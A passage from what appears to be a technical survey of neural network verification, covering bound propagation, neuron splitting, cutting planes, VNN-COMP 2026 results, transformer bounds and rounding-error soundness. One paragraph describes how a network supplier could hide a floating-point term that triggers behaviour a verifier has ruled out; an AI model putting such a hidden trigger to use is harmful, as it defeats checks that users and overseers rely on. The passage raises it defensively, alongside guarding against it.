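Having few inputs also helps, because most on-off patterns then cannot occur. Soltanalian checked networks with three inputs and a single layer of 32 neurons. In principle, 32 neurons have about 4.3 billion on-off patterns, but the maximum output must lie at one of at most 8,436 points, where the planes on which neurons switch meet each other or the sides of the input box. This helps little with images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, no method can do much better than such enumeration as the number of inputs grows.

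In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) ran a mixed-integer solver on 100 small colour images. Solving time rose almost exponentially with the number of binary variables, from milliseconds to hundreds of seconds, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. Enlarging either the region or the network adds binary variables, because more neurons can then switch. There is no fixed number of binary variables at which the method fails, though, since MIPVerify averaged 46 seconds on a network with 312 unstable neurons.

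By 2026, mixed-integer solving had become a tool for small networks. According to Vidal and Ferry, the leading verifiers now combine branch and bound with bound propagation, which passes bounds through the layers without solving a linear program for each neuron. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, still uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, with bounds from bound propagation. Another entrant, Bright, can use a mixed-integer solver for individual parts of its search.

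## Bound propagation and splitting on neurons

Bound propagation passes guaranteed ranges or linear bounds through the network's layers instead of solving the linear programs of the exact encoding. It needs little more than matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of subproblems at once.

The example is again the network from the exact encoding. It has two neurons, y₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5) and y₂ = ReLU(x), and its output is f(x) = y₁ − y₂ for x between −1 and 1. The true minimum of f is −0.5, and the task is to prove that f is above −0.6.

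### Intervals

Interval propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each number in the network. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b and each input lies between its limits l and u. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

lowest y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

highest y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

A weighted sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at their minimum and inputs with negative weights are at their maximum. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. In the example, the lower bound on f is −1, as before.

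That bound combines y₁ = 0 with y₂ = 1, which no input produces. The output y₂ is 1 only at x = 1, where y₁ is 0.5. The bound includes this impossible combination because it uses a separate range for each neuron, although both neurons depend on the same input.

The error grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a layer that computes their sum and their difference. Both results lie between −2 and 2. Adding them gives twice the first input, which also lies between −2 and 2, but the interval bounds are −4 and 4. If a network applied this layer ten times, its outputs would lie between −32 and 32, but the interval bounds would be −1,024 and 1,024.

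Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw the same effect when they used intervals for some inner neurons to save memory. On networks with 256 neurons per layer, their lower bound was practically the same as the ordinary linear bound with two such layers, but differed from it by 5.6 with four layers and by 792 with six.

### Linear bounds carried back to the input

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds the output by a linear function of the input. It works backward from the output:

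1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with a straight line. Use a line below the ReLU if its weight in the sum is positive and a line above it if the weight is negative.
3. Write each neuron's input in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and combine terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the result smallest.

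The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation, u(s − l)/(u − l), where s is the neuron's input and l and u are its lower and upper bounds. The lower line is αs, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Stable neurons need no approximation.

In the example, y₁ has a positive weight and y₂ has a negative one. The bound is therefore

f(x) ≥ α(x − 0.5) − (x + 1)/2 = (α − 0.5)x − 0.5α − 0.5

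Both neurons are now written in terms of the same x, so their contributions can partly cancel, which is not possible with intervals. Li and colleagues compare the computation required for this procedure to that required for the backward pass that computes gradients in training.

The lines depend on the limits of every unstable neuron. A verifier can find these limits by treating each neuron as the output and running the same procedure from there. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) skip this step where intervals are already exact, as they are for the first layer's weighted sums.

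### Tuning the slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some are much tighter than others. With α = 0 the example's bound is −1, reached at x = 1. With α = 1 it is −1.5, reached at x = −1. With α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel, and the bound is −0.75 everywhere.

CROWN chooses slopes by a rule of thumb. One common rule sets the slope to 0 when a neuron's input range extends further below zero than above it. The input to y₁ ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so this rule gives α = 0 and a bound of −1, which is no better than the interval bound.

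α-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. At α = 0 the worst input is x = 1, where the bound rises by 0.5 for each unit added to α. A step of size 1 reaches α = 0.5 and the bound of −0.75. Beyond that, x = −1 becomes the worst input and the bound falls again. In larger networks, LeCates and Wu start from CROWN's slopes and, after each step, move any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end.

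The bound is still valid if the tuning stops before finding the best slopes, though it may be loose. The best value here, −0.75, matches the one from the linear program over the triangle relaxation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beta-CROWN* that the two always match when the neurons' limits are fixed and the slopes are optimal. Tuned bound propagation can therefore replace the linear-programming solver without losing tightness.

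### Splitting a neuron

Since −0.75 is still too low, the verifier splits y₂ into its off and on cases, which divides the region at x = 0. On the left, y₂ is 0, and a slope of 0 for y₁ gives f ≥ 0. On the right, y₂ equals x, and a slope of 1 for y₁ gives f ≥ (x − 0.5) − x = −0.5. Both bounds are above −0.6, which completes the proof. The old slope of 0.5 would still give −0.75 on the right, so the verifier has to tune the slopes again after a split.

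With one input x, a split shortens the range of x. With more inputs, it usually cuts the box at an angle, and plain CROWN cannot use such a constraint. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, and the search is considering the case where a neuron with input x − y is on. Without the split constraint, the lowest value of 2x − y is −3, at x = −1 and y = 1, where the neuron is off.

Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, subtracts a multiple of the constraint:

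2x − y ≥ 2x − y − β(x − y) = (2 − β)x + (β − 1)y, for any β ≥ 0

The inequality holds because x − y cannot be negative in this case. With β = 1 the right-hand side is x, so the bound is −1, the true minimum. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes, and any multiplier of zero or more gives a valid bound.

Multipliers also help detect combinations of cases that cannot occur. Suppose the search sets y₁ on and y₂ off, which would require x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ 0. Then f is x − 0.5, and its lowest value over the original range is −1.5. No neuron is left to split, so a search with plain CROWN bounds could not continue. With a multiplier β on both constraints, the bound becomes x − 0.5 + 0.5β. This grows without limit as β increases, which proves that no input satisfies both constraints. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks,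 whereas CROWN needs a linear-programming solver to detect the impossible cases.

### Which neuron to split

The choice of neuron matters even in the example. If the verifier splits y₁ and keeps the old limits for y₂, the bound stays at −0.75 on both sides.

A widely used rule called BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching takes a few of BaBSR's best candidates, computes the bounds each would give, and picks the best. In the example it would choose y₂.

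Wang and colleagues tested both rules on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per property:

| Bounds | Choice of neuron | Average time | Average branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 seconds | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 seconds | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | Filtered smart branching | 118 seconds | 208,018 | 3% |

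The better rule roughly halved the time, but the switch from linear programs to bound propagation mattered far more. The verifier with linear programs processed about one branch every two seconds, while β-CROWN processed about 1,800 per second. The ratio is rough because the figures for linear programs come from an earlier paper. *Fast and Complete*, which propagated bounds on a GPU but left out the split constraints, averaged 695 seconds and timed out on 17% of the properties.

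E-Globe, the 2026 verifier of Li and colleagues, also uses the search for counterexamples to choose splits. It searches for a real input with a low output, records which neurons are on and off for that input, and prioritises splits that fit this pattern. The lower bounds improved faster than with filtered smart branching alone.

For a network with only a few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. α,β-CROWN usually picks the input that can move the linear bound most, which is the one with the largest |a|(u − l), where a is the input's coefficient in that bound.

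### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes cannot raise the example's bound above −0.75 without a split. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how much this kind of limit matters in practice. They showed that existing verifiers based on linear relaxations were all special cases of one framework, then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds the framework allows for networks that classify digits and small colour images.

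Even these optimal bounds left open most of the gap between the robustness verifiers could prove and the robustness attacks failed to disprove. Salman and colleagues concluded that the whole family of methods is inherently limited. A better solver for the same relaxation would therefore not help much.

In the example, the relaxed solution (x = 0.5, y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0.75) lies inside both neurons' triangles, so no constraint on a single neuron excludes it. A constraint on both neurons does:

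y₂ ≤ y₁ + 0.5

This constraint is valid because the two neurons' inputs differ by 0.5, and ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. Adding it raises the bound to −0.5, the exact minimum, without a split. Multi-neuron relaxations such as kPoly and PRIMA add constraints like this for small groups of neurons.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time, by treating the neuron's inputs separately. Take y = ReLU(p + q), with p and q between −1 and 1. The triangle uses only the sum, so at p = 1 and q = −1 it allows y to be as high as 1, but the true value is 0. The inequality y ≤ 1 + q is also valid, because p is at most 1, and it forces y to be 0 at that point. This approach can't help in the running example, because each neuron there has a single input.

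Wang and colleagues compared these methods with β-CROWN on 1,000 test images per network. The table gives the share of images for which each method proved robustness. OptC2V is an algorithm from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, and a dash means it could not run.

| Network | CROWN | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splitting | Most that could be proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
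| Digits, small convolutional | 15.8% | 34.7% | 43.6% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Digits, large convolutional | 71.1% | 73.6% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| Colour images, small convolutional | 35.9% | 39.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| Colour images, residual | 24.1% | 24.5% | – | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

On the first network, the tighter relaxations verified many more images than CROWN, but splitting on neurons with the looser triangle relaxation verified even more. Splitting was also faster on that network, taking 7 seconds per image compared with 42 for PRIMA and 477 for kPoly. On the residual network, there was almost no room for improvement.

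Semidefinite relaxations capture interactions between neurons, but the optimisation they use needs more computation. On another digit classifier, one such method took more than 20 hours per image and proved 43.4% of the images robust, while β-CROWN proved 70.5% robust in about 21 seconds per image.

### Cutting planes

Splitting and tighter relaxations can work together. A cutting plane, such as y₂ ≤ y₁ + 0.5, is an extra linear constraint that removes solutions of the relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network. Solvers for mixed-integer programs generate many cutting planes automatically.

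Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, noticed that a mixed-integer solver could quickly settle some problems on which the specialised verifiers timed out, sometimes without branching. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives every cutting plane its own multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits. A cut can involve neurons from any layers and the binary variables of the exact encoding.

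GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a commercial solver with branching switched off. The solver runs on CPUs while the GPU keeps splitting, so a slow solver does not delay the search. The search handles the easiest subproblems first because better cuts arrive later.

On the small image classifier in the timing comparison, cutting planes reduced the average time from 118 seconds to 4 and the average number of branches from about 208,000 to 2,600. GCP-CROWN settled every property for that network and for two related ones. The gain was small on one of these, where GCP-CROWN took 3.9 seconds and β-CROWN took 5.7. On a harder set of 30 properties, GCP-CROWN proved at least 22, twice as many as the best tools in the 2021 VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition.

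These cuts are more effective than the narrower multi-neuron constraints. In the 2022 competition, α,β-CROWN with GCP-CROWN proved 25 of 30 properties on a similar benchmark. The next-best tool, which combined multi-neuron relaxations with branch and bound, proved 19.

### Learning from finished subproblems

Cuts from a general-purpose solver stop helping on large networks, because the solver may not return any before time runs out. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from them on networks with 14 to 32 million parameters. Their alternative, BICCOS, gets its cuts from the branch-and-bound search.

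If the search has proved the property for every input that turns off both neurons A and B, any counterexample must turn on at least one of them. Let the binary variables z_A and z_B equal 1 when their neurons are on. The condition is then the constraint z_A + z_B ≥ 1, which can tighten bounds in subproblems where the search has not yet split either neuron.

Unless it is shortened, this constraint is useless for the rest of the same search. If the search split A first, the remaining subproblems either have A on or have A off and B on, so they all satisfy the constraint already. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten it by dropping the splits that improved the bound least and checking whether the proof still works. If the proof still works with only B off, any counterexample must have B on, and the search can use that in every remaining subproblem.

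BICCOS also begins with several shallow searches that split different neurons, because a cut from one search is valid in all the others. It then continues with a single search and explores the subproblems with the fewest splits first, since these give the shortest cuts.

Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with β-CROWN on two benchmarks of large image classifiers. On the first, BICCOS proved 125 properties and β-CROWN proved 119, out of at most 168 that could hold. On the second, BICCOS proved 140 and β-CROWN proved 135, out of at most 157.

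NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in satisfiability solvers, according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It treats each neuron's on-off state as a true-or-false variable and assigns the variables one by one. After each assignment, it uses the bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, it records a clause that rules out the combination of states responsible.

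For A and B, the clause would be "A is on or B is on". If the solver later turns A off, the clause forces B on, so the solver doesn't have to compute a bound for the case where B is off. A clause has this effect only when all but one of its neurons have fixed states, while the linear constraint in BICCOS can improve bounds earlier.

NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 competition and, according to Ladner and colleagues, fourth in 2026. These results do not isolate the effect of clause learning, because NeuralSAT also relies on the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN.

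### Updating the limits after a split

Splitting y₁ in the example achieved nothing because the limits on y₂'s input stayed at −1 and 1. On the left side of that split, x is at most 0.5, so the upper limit can be lowered to 0.5. The line above y₂ then becomes (x + 1)/3, and the bound on f rises to −0.5. On the right side, x is at least 0.5, so y₂ is always on and f is exactly −0.5, which completes the proof.

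Verifiers usually don't recompute these limits because a network has far more inner neurons than outputs. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where recomputing the limits can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Their method takes 0.3 seconds because it stores each neuron's linear bounds from the start of the search and then just re-evaluates them over a smaller region.

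The simpler version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1 and a split requires x + y ≤ −1. Since y is at least −1, x is at most 0, and the same holds for y. For a neuron with input x + y + 0.5, the smaller box lowers the upper bound on that input from 2.5 to 0.5.

Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each selected neuron. In this case the neuron's input is at most −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the neuron is always off. With one constraint, the method finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting the values at which a coefficient changes sign. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds, while a commercial linear-programming solver took 2.47 seconds, even though the researchers stopped it after ten iterations.

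The output bound can also supply a constraint. In the example, CROWN with slope 0 gives f ≥ −0.5x − 0.5, which is above −0.6 whenever x is below 0.2. Only inputs from 0.2 to 1 remain, and y₂ is always on there, so a slope of 1 gives f ≥ −0.5. This proves the property without any splitting. A slope of 0.5 gives the best overall bound, but it would not have helped, because its bound is −0.75 everywhere and excludes no part of the region.

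Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three benchmarks that call for splitting the inputs. The times are totals over the properties proved.

| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Subproblems, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 seconds | 98 seconds | 84 seconds |
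| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 seconds | 150 seconds | 169 seconds |
| Networks for computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 seconds | 1,166 seconds | 2,846 seconds |

Complete clipping left the fewest subproblems, but on the last benchmark it took more time than it saved. It was most useful on the hardest problems. For one stability property of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping.

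On the two benchmarks of large image classifiers, clipping raised β-CROWN's totals from 119 to 126 and from 135 to 140. Clipping and BICCOS together reached 131 and 144. BICCOS alone proved 121 and 138 in these runs, fewer than originally reported, so its learned cuts may help less on large networks than they first appeared to.

### Bounds on rule lists and bounds on networks

CORELS and these verifiers both discard a whole region when a bound passes a threshold, but their bounds differ. CORELS counts errors exactly on a fixed table of records, and its bound never falls as a rule list grows.

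A verifier cannot check infinitely many inputs one by one, so it has to bound the range of each neuron's values, layer by layer. Every unstable neuron adds some error, and later layers can amplify it, so the bound tends to loosen as a network gets deeper. Splitting on a neuron removes the error from that neuron but does not guarantee a tighter overall bound, as the split on y₁ showed.

Both kinds of search save time by reusing results. CORELS uses a map to detect the same rules in a different order, and BICCOS and NeuralSAT reuse what they have proved about a combination of neuron states in other parts of the search. CORELS counts errors in whole numbers, but the leading network verifiers compute their bounds in floating-point arithmetic, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding error, as LeCates and Wu point out.

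## How large a network can be verified, and when to trust the verdict

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, is the broadest test of neural network verifiers. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks, compared with 16 benchmarks in the 2025 edition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. Each instance is a verification problem with a time limit, on average a little over two minutes. A tool can prove the property, return a counterexample or stop without an answer.

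A correct answer scores 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and giving up scores zero. If every wrong answer were detected, guessing would raise a tool's expected score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses were right. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, for a maximum total of 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
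| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. Vibecheck came close behind, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. NeuralSAT would have finished third if it had given up wherever it answered wrongly.

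SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a standard attack and then computes bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs.

The 94% is a success rate on these benchmarks, not on networks in general. Developers of the tools propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count, and the α,β-CROWN team contributed to seven of the 24. Some choices make the test harder, such as that team's decision to remove the images that plain CROWN could already verify for two sets of image classifiers.

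### Why parameter counts mislead

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on eight of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
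| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

The largest network, VGG-16, is among those the verifier solved completely. The properties checked for it range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A slight change to one pixel leaves most neurons in the same state, so the verifier has few neurons to split on, however many weights the network has.

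The vision transformers have about 1,800 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN failed on more than a third of their instances. In these instances, all 3,072 input values can change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. The developers made these models easier to verify than typical transformers by using two or three layers, three attention heads and a simpler form of normalisation. The models classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

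The drone benchmark has just 275 parameters and six inputs, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. Stability has to hold across a large part of the controller's state space, so a verifier has to split that region many times.

ReluSplitter, another benchmark, shows most directly that size is the wrong measure of difficulty. It rewrites an existing network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The rewrite doesn't change whether the property holds, but makes it harder to prove. PyRAT settled 78% of the benchmark's instances, and the top two tools settled all of them.

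Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not get right, 190 come from five benchmarks of image classifiers in which every pixel can change.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Certified training reduces a bound on a network's error over a region around each training example, whereas ordinary training reduces only the error on the examples themselves. Certified training therefore produces weights for which the bounds are tight. This is why two classifiers with the same architecture could differ almost fortyfold in MIPVerify's running time.

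Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers for a new benchmark with MTL-IBP, which mixes two estimates of the worst error in a region. The estimate from an attack tends to be too low because the attack may miss the worst input, while the estimate from interval bounds is too high. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Certified" in the table means that the network classifies the image correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no change within the radius alters the label.

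| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

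Training the standard CIFAR-10 network to be robust at four times the radius lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 26 percentage points. But it also let a verifier settle nearly every query about the network at that radius, with only 1.3% timing out.

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%) remained unresolved after about 35 days of computing on those queries alone. They leave open whether widening the CIFAR-10 network made it more robust at a radius of 2/255. The wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but if every timed-out image is robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, while the standard network's could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%.

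The competition used 60 of these queries, chosen to include many slow ones, and allowed about six minutes for each. α,β-CROWN settled 38, and no other tool settled more than 33.

### Memory runs out on slopes

A verifier can also fail because it runs out of memory. The network's weights are a likely cause, since they have to fit on the GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% for plain CROWN bounds on very wide networks and left the bounds unchanged.

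It saved nothing in a full branch-and-bound search, where the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN take up most of the memory because each unstable neuron needs a separate slope for every output being bounded and every subproblem in progress. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the search needed 212 megabytes with 512 subproblems at a time and about 1.5 gigabytes with 4,096. A residual network with 95 megabytes of weights needed more than 4 gigabytes for its slopes before any splitting began. One of the competition's vision transformers, with 0.3 megabytes of weights, needed a gigabyte for a search of only 78 subproblems.

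Processing fewer subproblems at once would save memory but give up much of the speed that made bound propagation on GPUs so effective. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the slopes themselves have to be divided among GPUs, which they have not yet done.

### Verifying a transformer's output

An attention head is harder to bound than a ReLU neuron, which has one input and two linear cases. The head computes a score for each token by multiplying two sets of numbers that both depend on the input. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so each weight depends on every score. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, bound the multiplication more tightly, using linear bounds with adjustable parameters.

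Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, address the softmax. Suppose a verifier knows a range for each token's score and wants the lowest possible value of the head's output in some direction. That output is a weighted average

(c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K)

where c is what each token contributes and y is the exponential of its score. Raising y for a token whose c is below the current average pulls the average down, and raising it for a token above the average pushes it up. At the minimum, every token below the average can therefore have its highest score and every token above it its lowest. After sorting the tokens by c, it is enough to try each place where the switch from highest to lowest could happen.

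Take three tokens with c equal to 0, 2 and 3, and let each y lie between 1 and 2. There are four places to switch:

- With all three low, the average is 5/3.
- With the first high, it is (0 + 2 + 3)/(2 + 1 + 1) = 1.25.
- With the first two high, it is (0 + 4 + 3)/(2 + 2 + 1) = 1.4.
- With all three high, it is 5/3 again.

The exact minimum is 1.25. Bounding each softmax weight separately would give a lower bound of only 1.0, because it lets the second and third weights both drop to 0.2 while the first stays at or below 0.5. For 49 tokens, the method checks 50 candidates instead of the 2⁴⁹ combinations of high and low scores.

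Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on small transformers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with pixel changes of up to 0.03. For models with 16 tokens, the share of correctly classified images that had a proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. For models with 49 tokens, it reached 92.5%, up from 46.5%. With all ten digits, the absolute gain was much smaller, from 0.1% to 1.2%. On a fuller block that classifies images of clothing and has a nonlinear layer after the attention, the certified share of all test images rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at a radius of 0.02.

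These models have a single attention block and no layer normalisation. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can do better using only the separate range of each score. A better method has to use information those ranges discard, such as which scores cannot both be high for the same input.

Zhang and colleagues, who certified attention heads in GPT-2, also tried to verify the whole model's next token. GPT-2 has 12 blocks, 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and directly bounding the output for every token is infeasible. Their method instead uses a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it verified 54% of 50 inputs against changes of up to 0.002 in the numbers that represent the text, but some verdicts in the tests were unsound. A multiplier of 2.0 lowered the rate to 40% and produced no unsound verdicts in 450 checks, which also covered a smaller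 model. Those checks cover only samples, so unless something else guarantees that 2.0 is large enough, the verdicts for GPT-2 are well-tested estimates, not certificates.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies language models with zonotopes, which several of the competition's tools also use. A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus several terms that each vary between limits. Neurons can share terms, so the terms can cancel, which is not possible with intervals. NeuralSAT's developers have proposed ZonoGPT, a variant for large GPT models. At that size, zonotope verifiers are usually sound but incomplete.

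All these methods cover small numerical changes around one input. Claims about all texts of any length need different mathematics. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) approximates a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string and assigns it a number. The method tabulates the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length, then compresses the table into an automaton with a few states.

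The obstacle is the size of the table, which would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries for GPT-2's vocabulary with beginnings and endings of at most two tokens. A companion test checks whether a model's outputs follow roughly the same distribution as a given automaton, but it uses random samples and has a chosen probability of error. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the approach on a real-world transformer. Their first step needs a small correction because the formula for attention divides by the total weight twice.

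### Rounding errors and the deployed network

A sound algorithm can still give a wrong verdict if the computer's arithmetic differs from exact arithmetic. The 32-bit floating-point format holds about seven significant digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217.

Suppose a network adds up x, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, with x between 0.6 and 1. The exact sum is x, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can prove that it is at least 0.6. A computer that adds from left to right rounds the first sum back to 16,777,216 and gets 0. If it adds the two large numbers first, it gets x. A network's supplier could hide such a term in it and use it to trigger behaviour that the verifier has ruled out. With ordinary weights, rounding errors are far smaller and matter mainly when the proven margin is close to zero.

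A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, that gives a range from 0 to 2, which is too wide to prove the property but contains both answers. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds account for floating-point error on CPUs. Most of the fastest tools come with no such guarantee for their GPU computations. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi likewise prove soundness for exact arithmetic but report results from ordinary floating-point runs.

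Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the stated limits exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output counted as a violation only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that these verdicts still depend on the software.

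There can be a larger gap between the verified network and the system people use. One of the competition's benchmarks concerns networks that look up records in a database. The original system has several networks, and the first one's output determines which runs next. Verifiers handle such switches badly, so the developers trained a single larger network to replace the several. A proof about that network does not apply to the original system.

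The sentence classifiers have a similar gap. Another model turns each sentence into a vector, and verifiers check only the small network that classifies a vector of 30 numbers. To define a region to check, the developers generated rewordings of a sentence and took the smallest box that contains all the rewordings' vectors. A proof covers every vector in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. A counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces, so the counterexamples that verifiers found in 662 of the 1,080 boxes do not show that 662 sentences have a rewording the network misclassifies.

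### Hidden counterexamples and undetected errors

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but competition organisers have no such check for a claimed proof. When tools disagree, a tool that claims a counterexample has to produce it, and if none produces a valid one, the organisers count the proof as correct.

Under this rule, tools can get credit without proving anything. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proven if the estimate contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. The competition nevertheless credited it with 204 proofs and counted only two wrong answers. On a benchmark of image generators, it was credited with nine proofs, more than any other tool.

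The vision transformers raise the same problem. ACT, which came tenth overall, received credit for proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's developers had removed almost every image for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. On another benchmark, of distorted digits, eight of the 72 properties were false. ACT found a counterexample to one and gave wrong answers on the other seven. Its perfect score on transformers therefore needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

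SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, tests for such errors by planting counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. A tool that reports "proven" whenever an attack fails would do badly on it. In 2026, α,β-CROWN gave 14 proofs, 45 counterexamples and one wrong answer on the benchmark's 60 instances. The penalty for the wrong answer put it behind Vibecheck, which had 53 correct answers and none wrong. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. CORA found none of the counterexamples, but its 14 proofs were all correct, so a tool that is poor at finding counterexamples can still be trustworthy when it reports a proof.

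Another benchmark consists of 100 networks translated from logic formulas whose answers are known in advance. Fifty of the formulas are satisfiable and 50 are not. The translation is similar to the one used in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The top two tools got all 100 right.

The organisers counted 1,135 wrong answers across the main track, but this total includes counterexamples that were missing or failed the check, as well as false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, accounts for 955, and its developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. ACT's three penalties on the aircraft networks must also include at least two failed counterexamples, because there was only one violated property it could have falsely proved. The published totals don't separate failed counterexamples from false proofs, although only false proofs make a certificate worthless.

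### Proofs that a second program can check

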